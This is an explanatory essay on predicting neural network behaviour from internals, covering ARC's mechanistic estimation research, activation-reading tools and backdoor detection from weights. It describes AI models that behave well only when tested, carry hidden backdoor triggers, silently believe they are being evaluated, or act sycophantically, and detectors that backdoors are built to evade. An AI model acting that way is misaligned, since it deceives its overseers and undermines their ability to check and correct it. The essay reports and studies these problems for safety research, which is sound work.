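The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a, b and c can each be 1 for true or 0 for false, and a puzzle requires at least one of them to be true. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) gives 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network that adds up 1,000 formulas like this outputs 1,000 only when its input meets all 1,000 requirements. Finding out whether the network can ever output 1,000 is therefore the same as finding out whether the puzzle has a solution. (Some extra neurons and limits exclude fractions, such as a = b = c = 1/3.)

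This result is about the hardest networks, and others can be much easier. Katz and colleagues also built a tool that proved facts about 300-neuron ReLU networks for steering aircraft away from collisions. Later tools can handle some image recognisers with millions of weights, mostly for narrow questions such as whether any slight change to one photograph would change its label. It is much harder to prove that no prompt would make a chatbot give dangerous instructions, because prompts vary far more than slightly altered photographs and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the dangerous outputs.

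### Estimating how often something happens

If we can't prove that a network never gives a certain output, we can still estimate how often it does. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. With N inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. About 10,000 runs are enough to distinguish a probability of 49% from one of 50%.

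Sampling works badly for rare events. If a model fails on one input in a trillion, a billion runs will almost certainly show no failures. Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation* that such failures still matter because they can become much more common when the inputs change. In Hilton's example, a model behaves well until it finds evidence that the year is 2032. Testers could put false dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit.

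The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation where Hilton works, wants to estimate the probability of such events from a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simplified example. Suppose a program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions are met, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities separately.

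The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Testing each condition separately would not reveal this, so the evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the model and its inputs. A tiny probability also does not prove that the model is safe. If a fraction 10⁻¹⁸ of the 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts led to a catastrophe, there would be 10²⁹ dangerous prompts, and someone might look for one on purpose.

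### The matching sampling principle

The centre's research rests on a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, it says, there is a method of estimating the average output that does at least as well as sampling. The method receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which can't be much longer than the weights themselves. For any tolerance ε, it must meet three requirements:

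1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error of sampling with that many inputs.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

If ε = 0.01, for example, the method gets about as much computing time as 10,000 runs of the network and must be at least as accurate as the average of their outputs.

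This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The centre closes it by splitting the input into two parts, one of which is called the context. The method is given a random value of the context and must estimate the average output over the other part. A context of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so a short explanation cannot list an answer for each.

An algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate, so people don't have to be able to read it. The Alignment Research Center expects it to be written in some formal language and to be perhaps as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. Most interpretability research aims instead to give people a partial understanding of a network.

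The method aims only to match sampling because sometimes little more is possible. Suppose a function takes 100 bits and ignores the last 90, and its outputs for the 1,024 combinations of the first ten follow no pattern. Given an explanation that the last 90 bits don't matter, the method can run all 1,024 cases and get the exact average, if it has enough time. If it has time for only 512, it must guess the rest, and will do only slightly better than sampling. The centre hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, because they have far more structure to exploit.

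### What "mechanistic" rules out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, describes a mechanistic method as one that must not assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. This applies to parts of a network as well as the whole. For instance, if the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the method must not assume that they do so on other inputs.

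A function that takes 30 bits and outputs 0 or 1 illustrates the difference. Suppose a simple analysis of its structure gives an estimated average output of about 0, but the function outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method counts the 100 known outputs and keeps its original estimate for the rest, which gives 100/2³⁰, or about 0.0000001.

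Most people would trust sampling here, and they would usually be right. The Alignment Research Center replies that if the function always outputs 1, there should be a short explanation of why, and a mechanistic method that has this explanation will give the right answer. Without it, the method's estimate can be very poor. The Center accepts this risk because training rewards a model for looking good on the inputs people check. If a model behaves well only when tested, its behaviour in tests is a bad guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

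Mechanistic methods can still use random numbers to choose which cases to examine. They can also use samples to learn about a model's inputs, such as how often people ask for help with homework. The researcher defends sampling inputs on the grounds that training, which has shaped the model, possibly in ways that fool its developers, has not shaped the world that supplies the inputs.

### Analysing a random network without running it

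*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a method can work on simple networks. In an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Wu and colleagues draw all the weights at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. They then fix the weights and estimate the network's average output over random inputs, also drawn from a bell curve. The estimate is for that particular network, whereas much of the theory of random networks describes averages over many networks.

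The method passes a summary of all the inputs through the layers, without running the network on any of them. The summary consists of cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances, which measure how much numbers vary and how much they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are 0 for a bell curve, so they measure departures from that shape.

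1. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. It works out how the layer's weights change them. If the weights form a table W, the list of means μ becomes Wμ and the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.
3. It estimates how the activation function, such as ReLU, changes the cumulants.
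4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, then applies the last set of weights and reports the mean of the output.

A small network shows where the error comes from. Its inputs, x1 and x2, are independent standard normal variables, and its first layer computes 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 and 0.8·x1 − 0.6·x2. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. ReLU turns them into activations h1 and h2, each with a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34; apart from rounding, these values are exact.

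Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(3·h1 − h2). The sum inside the ReLU has a mean of about 0.80 and a variance of about 3.4. A method that tracks only means and covariances assumes this sum follows a bell curve and estimates an average output of 1.20, but the correct average is 1.03. The estimate is too high because h1 and h2 are never negative and are often exactly 0, so the sum doesn't follow a bell curve.

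In a wide network, each sum has hundreds of terms and usually comes much closer to a bell curve. Tracking third-order and higher cumulants corrects for some of the remaining difference. If K is the highest order tracked, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. But there are nᴷ cumulants of order K, or about 17 million when n = 256 and K = 3. Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store them when K is at least 3, which reduces the work by a factor of about n.

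Each neuron's covariance with itself also needed separate treatment. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 when n = 256, so its square and higher powers are small enough to ignore. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is around 1, so the powers don't get smaller. Without this correction and a related one, the error did not fall as the network got wider.

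### The theorem and the tests

To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is cheaper by a factor of n, the width of the network. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays the same as the width grows.
- The weights are independent draws from the bell curve described above.
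- The activation functions are polynomials.
- The tolerance is small, with ε² at most about 1/n², but does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

For larger tolerances, the proof shows only that a mechanistic method can match sampling. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it. The guarantee also holds only on average over random weights, so the method could do badly on a particular network.

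Tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons support the theory. Wu and colleagues found the true averages by running each network about 17 billion times. Their best methods were more accurate than sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The method had a bigger advantage on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a check for whether a number was above 3, then estimated how often it was, using a budget equivalent to 5,695 runs. When the probability is below about 1 in 5,695, guessing 0 is more accurate than sampling with that budget. The mechanistic method had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative tested until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million.

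These comparisons count arithmetic operations. But the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the mechanistic method often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously tried to make the code fast.

### Deeper networks and trained networks

The advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. With 256 neurons per layer, the best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the error eight times as large when K = 3, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth.

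The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges this weakness and invites outsiders to find better methods for random networks, whether or not they use sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first full phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give cumulant-based methods a better chance. The first phase suggests that sampling is still hard to beat on deep networks, even with random weights, but it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that a good mechanistic method exists.

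Training causes a more serious problem because it can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only low-order ones will miss them. The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a method for random networks, since networks start with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimate each time training changes the weights, using extra "advice" about which features to track. Nobody has yet worked out how to do this in general.

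The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how hard even tiny trained networks can be to analyse. It studies three networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers. Its output is made of a few straight pieces, like that of the two-neuron network. By examining each piece, the researchers worked out that the network gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. This took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

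For a network with 32 weights that handles lists of three numbers, the researchers estimated accuracy about as well as sampling does. The third network has 432 weights, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what some of its neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number before the most recent one, or 0 if none of those numbers is positive. But they couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. Examining every piece of the function the network computes would not work either, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.

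### Why the centre wants to watch training

The Alignment Research Center hopes to explain trained networks by recording their structure as it forms. In one version of its matching sampling principle, called "train and explain", a second algorithm runs alongside training. It receives the same random choices as the training process and builds up an explanation as the weights change. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computing time doubles, which the centre considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

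The finished weights also might not be enough to detect hidden behaviour. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble any program so well that inspecting the code would reveal, in practice, nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. The Alignment Research Center therefore believes that reliably detecting hidden behaviour in the worst case requires watching the network develop.

A program's code can fix its behaviour even when that behaviour is hard to compute from the code. Suppose a developer multiplies two secret prime numbers and stores only the product in a program. The program outputs 1 if its input is two whole numbers greater than 1 with that product, and 0 otherwise. If the stored number is 8,633, it is easy to find that 89 and 97 produce a 1. But if each prime has 1,000 digits, no published method would find them in a reasonable time on today's computers. Trying random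 inputs would not help, because almost every input gives 0. Yet someone who already knew the primes would know which input produces a 1, and could confirm it with a single run.

The stored number and the program determine which inputs give a 1, but in practice, finding those inputs may require knowing the program's history. An exact copy that arose by chance would give a 1 for the same primes, but there would be no record of anyone choosing them.

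The same problem could arise when a training procedure tries many random sets of weights and keeps one with an unusually high average output. An algorithm that watched the search could report the high average, but there may be no short proof of it from the weights alone. The Alignment Research Center accepts that the estimator would then have to trust the report. The training record is therefore useful, but it needs protection because a false record could lead to a false estimate. People who download a finished model usually don't have this record.

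It is unclear how often ordinary training makes behaviour as hard to recover from the weights as large primes are to recover from their product. Watching training helps only if an algorithm can recognise structure when it appears. The researcher admits that the centre does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and says that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

### Christiano's odds and the case for doubt

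Paul Christiano, who returned to the centre as executive director in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems broadly surpass humans and make its work obsolete (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). These goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and using those explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling.

Christiano says success depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a pattern is not much harder than finding it, which Christiano thinks is less than 50% likely. If the second bet is right, a process like the one that trains a network could also find an explanation of the network. If the approach fails, Christiano thinks there is a good chance the centre will find out within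 6 to 12 months.

The main evidence for both bets comes from mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computation. But researchers in those fields may have concentrated on patterns that people can explain, and training does not select for such patterns. AlgZoo is evidence against the second bet. A network with 432 weights is easy to train, but the centre's researchers have tried hard to explain one and have not succeeded. Hilton's experiments on small language models also found that searching for inputs likely to cause a rare output worked better than using the models' internals.

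One commenter on *Returning to ARC* reports solving the 432-weight network with a tool called ATLAS, which is said to calculate the accuracy from the weights. Its figure, 0.953019, matches a sampling estimate to all six digits. Independent calculations would rarely agree so closely unless the sample contained billions of lists, so the tool may have used the same lists as the sampling estimate. If so, it would explain the network's mistakes on those lists but would not meet the centre's challenge, which is to estimate accuracy on lists nobody has tried.

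Another commenter calls the programme "a bet on P=NP", the idea that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Christiano replies that the programme might well fail, but not for this reason. His reply seems right, because the matching sampling principle does not require a method to solve every puzzle that someone could build into a network. If a puzzle with 100 variables has one solution, sampling will almost certainly miss it and estimate a probability of 0. A mechanistic method that also estimated 0 would have matched sampling. Matching sampling is therefore not enough to find a single hidden trigger, and the centre needs explanations that let it do much better than sampling.

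A third objection is that even a complete explanation of a network's computation would cover only its narrow behaviour, whereas "it does what people want" is a broad description. An estimator can predict how often a precisely defined event will happen, but someone first has to define the event. Asked a similar question, Christiano says that the centre currently works on computations with exact definitions. It plans to move on to events that people can observe, and he admits he has only a partial account of how to handle properties that nobody can define directly.

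## How well internals predict what trained models do

Using a network's internals to predict its output counts as predicting counterfactual behaviour only if the prediction doesn't require running the network on that input. For example, if someone runs the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 10) on the input 12 and pauses it before the last step, the neurons hold 12 and 2. Anyone who knows the last step can then predict an output of 12 − 6·2 = 0, but this isn't a counterfactual prediction because the network has already been given the input. Someone who works out the same answer from the formula, without running the network on 12, has predicted counterfactual behaviour.

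A tool that reads activations can show that a model is about to make a mistake on a question it has been given. To predict how the model would answer a question it hasn't been given, researchers must work from the weights or from a mechanism they found while the model was processing other inputs. Tools that read activations already work on commercial language models, but most successful predictions about untested inputs involve tiny networks.

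### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing how a model solves a task helps to tell when its answers are wrong. They mostly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier researchers had found that a model can do this by comparing the price with each bound and then combining the two results.

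Huang and colleagues located the activations that hold such intermediate results on ordinary questions. They then changed the questions in ways that should not affect the answers, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works like this in the simplest case:

1. Run the model on an altered question. Record its answer and the activations that should hold the intermediate result.
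2. Run the model on an ordinary question that it answers correctly, but replace the matching activations with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer it gave to the altered question.
4. Repeat this with other ordinary questions. The more often the answers match, the more likely it is that the model answered the altered question correctly.

If the same intermediate result leads to the same answer in many settings, the model probably reached that answer by its usual mechanism. If the answer changes with the setting, something else in the altered question probably influenced it.

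The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other uses a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the question. The scores below measure how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones on altered questions. A score of 1 means every right answer ranked above every wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. Where a method had several versions, the table gives the best score.

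| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after the change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Naming who receives something, another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
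| Following an instruction, greater length | 97%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings. The probe scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions, better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but fell to 0.63 when the questions used a new currency format. It had apparently learned to recognise something that accompanied right answers only on familiar questions.

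The researchers found each mechanism using ordinary questions, and it still helped predict whether the model's answers to altered questions were correct. But they had to run the model on every altered question to make these predictions, so they already had its answers. Such predictions are useful when nobody knows the right answer, though they don't tell a developer which untried questions the model would get wrong.

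The method also depends on how well people understand the mechanism. Huang and colleagues had a very incomplete account of it for the multiple-choice exam, which covers subjects from law to algebra. On ordinary exam questions, confidence did slightly better than their method. Their test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Wrong answers are much rarer in normal use on most of these tasks, so a larger share of the method's warnings would be false alarms.

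The study also compared how much replacing an activation changes the output with how well that activation predicts wrong answers. Activations with strong effects were usually good predictors too. Some activations in early layers had strong effects but were little use for prediction, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Being able to change a model's output through an activation therefore doesn't guarantee that the activation will help predict the output.

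### Turning activations into text

A probe is built to answer one question chosen in advance. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Training it requires many examples of activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody has a reliable source of them.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe activations without needing descriptions already known to be correct. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the researchers can't check descriptions directly because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes. They instead start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and describes it in words. The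 other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. In another test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

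A description can allow a perfect reconstruction without explaining anything. For the two-neuron network, "the activations for the input 12" lets a reconstructor recover 12 and 2 by doing the calculation itself, but it doesn't explain what either neuron does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) presses this objection and points to how the training begins. Both copies first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text that came before each activation. A verbaliser could therefore do quite well by continuing to summarise the text.

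*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an early test by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes classified the same activations better. The paper also reports Anurin's finding that publicly released natural language autoencoders act largely as summarisers and often invent quotations from the input. A reconstructor for one model could use descriptions written for another, with a loss in performance equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Descriptions that work for two models probably contain more about the text both models read than about the internals of either.

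*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a test that makes summarising less helpful. Researchers fine-tuned copies of a model so that each hinted at a different secret word but never said it, and applied the original model's verbaliser to them. The user's message was identical for every copy of a given model, so a verbaliser that only rewrote that message could not tell the copies apart. But the copies' own hints are still visible, and a good guesser might work out the word from them.

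Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their findings with other methods. They compared transcripts of tests with transcripts of normal use, pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing, and edited test prompts to make them more realistic. In each case, the tool's measure of test awareness shifted in the expected direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and normal use. This leaves open whether that state is a belief about being tested, and externalists would say that activations alone may not be enough to decide.

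Unsupported claims may be easier to reduce. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that as training continues, descriptions of activations become more useful for predicting what a model does but also include more unsupported claims. The paper proposes training the reconstructor to model the range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. In tests on three model families, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

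Even a perfect verbaliser would describe only the current run. The two-neuron networks with w = 0 and w = 6 would get the same description when x = 5, though they respond differently when x = 12. Similarly, a model with a hidden trigger may have nothing unusual in its activations until the trigger appears in its input.

### Predicting behaviour on untried inputs

The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues, in which 270 small transformers learned to accept or reject rows of brackets, is a fairly clear case of predicting how networks will treat inputs without running them on those inputs. The researchers examined the networks' attention patterns, which show how strongly each position in a row draws on the others, on familiar rows where nearly all the networks gave the same answers. Networks whose attention followed the nesting of the brackets were more likely to apply the nesting rule to rows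 where the two possible rules gave different answers.

The prediction worked even for networks where removing those attention patterns suggested that the network did not rely on them. So the patterns seem to be more a symptom than a cause. The researchers also had to test many networks on the disputed rows to find the correlation. Someone with a single large model and an unknown trigger has no such collection of networks to learn from.

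Other researchers work from the weights. In *Weight Oracles*, a team at the University of Oxford trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, to read transformers with about 2,000 weights. The team first wanted it to predict a small network's output for a given input without running the network. When Qwen had to work out a whole block of the calculation at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%. It had learned to ignore the block's weights and use only the numbers the block receives. A program that did this would have scored 45.1%, because the block adds its result to those numbers.

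The team then split the calculation into smaller parts. Qwen estimated the result of each multiplication by weights, and ordinary code did the rest. This gave 99.0% accuracy on networks Qwen had not seen before. The result shows that a language model can learn to read weights, but the calculation follows the same steps as the network's own program. It also takes a lot of computation, since each prediction needs five passes through a model over a million times larger than the network it imitates.

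The team's second goal was to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They trained Qwen to answer questions about the weights of about 4,400 networks, such as whether any neurons were dead. Some of these networks had deliberate faults, but none had a backdoor. They then tested Qwen on 100 new networks, half of which had a backdoor designed to produce a chosen output when its trigger appeared. The weakest kind of backdoor typically worked only 40% to 90% of the time.

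The results depended on the kind of backdoor. The table compares Qwen with a detector that combines several hand-picked weight statistics. Scores use the same scale as before, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Kind of backdoor | Statistical detector | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Built to evade the statistical detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.52 | 0.74 |
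| Weak backdoor that doesn't always work | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Qwen was never much worse than the statistical detector and was far better on two of the four kinds. In a separate test that used only triggers at the start of the input, Qwen could catch 94% of the backdoored networks while wrongly flagging 20% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one network in 100 had a backdoor, Qwen would flag about 21 of every 100 networks, and on average only about one of those would have a backdoor.

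Detecting a backdoor also doesn't reveal its trigger or what the trigger does. The team concluded that Qwen recognises statistical traces that backdoors leave in the weights, not the backdoors themselves. Consistent with this, versions of Qwen that had first learned to calculate a network's outputs were worse at finding backdoors, scoring 0.73 overall against 0.81 for versions that had not. The team expects that detecting more sophisticated backdoors, including some based on cryptography, will require an oracle that carries out parts of the target network's calculation.

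### Can a general-purpose model read weights?

Qwen needed special training for this. Takehi and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could read and edit weights without such training. According to Ahmed's summary of their results in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could tell which game a small network had learned to play. It also raised the mathematics test score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the smaller model's weights.

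An edit can succeed through trial and error without much understanding. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study of language models as auditors of medical prediction networks, notes that GPT-6 Astra read the small networks from raw weights alone but used code and repeated testing to edit the larger ones. The study therefore tests several models with and without access to the weights and, separately, with and without the ability to calculate.

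Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra two language models, one of which was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell which was which from the weights alone, but it could when it was also allowed to inspect the models' attention patterns. The weights and program determine those patterns for any input, so the weights contained the necessary information, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't extract it by reading them.

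To test whether such readings come from understanding the weights or from remembering well-known datasets, Ahmed trained small image recognisers of about 125,000 weights and gave the weights as plain text to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Claude had no calculator or code and could not run the networks.

Claude was good at calculations that needed only a few of the numbers. For some networks, it correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three updates. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it noticed that the last layer's weights separated four outputs (the vehicle classes) from the other six (the animal classes). It also named the dataset correctly, with 90% and 92% confidence.

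To find out where the names came from, Ahmed renumbered the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were in different positions. The network recognised photographs as accurately as before. Claude still found the group of four, but named the classes as if they were in the usual order, calling automobiles deer and trucks horses. It misidentified all nine of the class pairs it interpreted. A reader who had followed the calculation from the pixels to the outputs would not have needed to know the order to name the classes.

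Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude decided that it classified photographs of animals. Claude correctly identified a part of the network that responded to dark green and favoured one of the outputs, but said that this output meant "frog" when it meant "trees".

Ahmed concludes that Claude combined accurate local arithmetic with guesses from familiar datasets. The experiment is a limited test of what is possible, because Ahmed ran most cases only once and studied a single model, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too hard for any reader. Ahmed also did not ask Claude to calculate a network's output for a particular input, which would have been the most direct test of whether it could predict counterfactual behaviour from weights.

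### When several explanations fit

Anyone who predicts behaviour from a mechanism has to choose an explanation of how the network works, and several explanations may fit the same evidence. For inputs between 0 and 10, all three of these descriptions are correct for the two-neuron network with w = 6:

- It returns the input.
- It returns the input, up to a maximum of 10.
- It returns the input minus 6 times whatever exceeds 10.

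For the input 12 they predict 12, 10 and 0, and only 0 is right. A simplified account of a network can therefore match it on every tested input and fail on the next one. Here the weights would show which prediction is right, but only to someone who examined the second neuron, which is 0 on all the tested inputs and might look unimportant.

Other disagreements don't affect predictions. We could describe the two activations by their sum s and difference d instead of by h1 and h2. For the input 12, s is 14 and d is 10, so the output is 3.5d − 2.5s = 35 − 35 = 0, as before. The two descriptions have different parts but always give the same output, so someone who only wants predictions can use either.

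Researchers face similar choices in large models. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a list of features, each of which ideally stands for one idea. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, report that there is no single correct list. Separately trained autoencoders can find different features in the same model, though the broader groups of activations they describe tend to be more stable. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that the algorithms inside models stay fairly consistent across training and model size, even when different parts carry them out. This is somewhat reassuring, because predicting behaviour may require knowing only the algorithm.

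A tool can also find something in a network that the network never uses. Hu and colleagues note that models may encode facts about language that are irrelevant to the task they were trained on, and a probe can read these facts accurately. Knowing them would not help predict the model's answers on that task.

At worst, a tool can report structure that isn't there. Ahmed scrambled the weights within each part of one of the CIFAR-10 networks, which reduced its accuracy to 7.78%, slightly worse than guessing. Claude correctly reported that the separation between vehicles and animals had gone, and its confidence fell to 45%. But it didn't realise that the weights were scrambled, and still said that they came from a network for colour photographs. Its evidence was a pattern that appeared in 3 of 16 filters in the trained network and 2 of 16 in the scrambled one. The pattern might have looked convincing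 without this comparison.

Researchers usually test whether part of a network matters by removing or changing it and seeing what happens to the output. This can miss causes that have a backup. Suppose we add a neuron, h3 = ReLU(x − h1), to the two-neuron network and change the output to y = h1 + h3 − 6·h2. When x = 5, h1 is 5, so h3 is 0 and the output is 5. Setting h1 to 0 raises h3 to 5, so the output is still 5. Removing only h3 also leaves the output at 5. Testing one neuron at a time would suggest that neither h1 nor h3 matters, but removing both reduces the output to 0.

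Trained models behave somewhat like this. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed attention heads from a model and later parts partly compensated, by an amount that varied across inputs. They recommend predicting what else should change if a part does the job people think it does. In the example, someone who watched h3 while setting h1 to 0 would have noticed the backup.

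### From labels to effects

Interpretability researchers have recently become more optimistic about labelling individual neurons. According to the Hindustan Times, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. He now puts the figure at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. He argues that earlier researchers often missed what a neuron's triggers had in common. One neuron in an image recogniser responded to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed arbitrary until he noticed that it responded to pointed shapes in general.

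Cammarata reports even higher figures for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that roughly 90% of the model's neuron "poles" have one main job and that only about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Thezvi considers the work important but cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

A label that describes when a neuron or feature is active doesn't necessarily describe its effect on the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active for the question "What is the color of grass?" and that both seemed to stand for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The researchers traced each feature's connections to later features and found that the second led mainly to features for web colour codes. They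 reasoned that it should matter for a question about those codes. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a certain prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means that Opus always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would score 0.5 on average. When Opus saw only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, which is how features are ordinarily described, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.355.

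Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. They also show what happens when someone changes a feature during a run, not what happens on a new input. Still, they suggest that a network could be hard to predict even if every neuron had an accurate label. Neel Nanda raises a related worry that a neuron for pointed objects may be harmless by itself but part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with one for socks. The number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of neurons.

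In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata replies that labels constrain each other like answers in a crossword, so each new label makes the rest easier to check. He says the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative. A good way to test that idea would be to use the labels to predict how a model will respond to unusual inputs, and to record the predictions before running the model.

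### What the laboratories now expect

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the DeepMind team had spent the previous year shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in Lindsey's priorities update.

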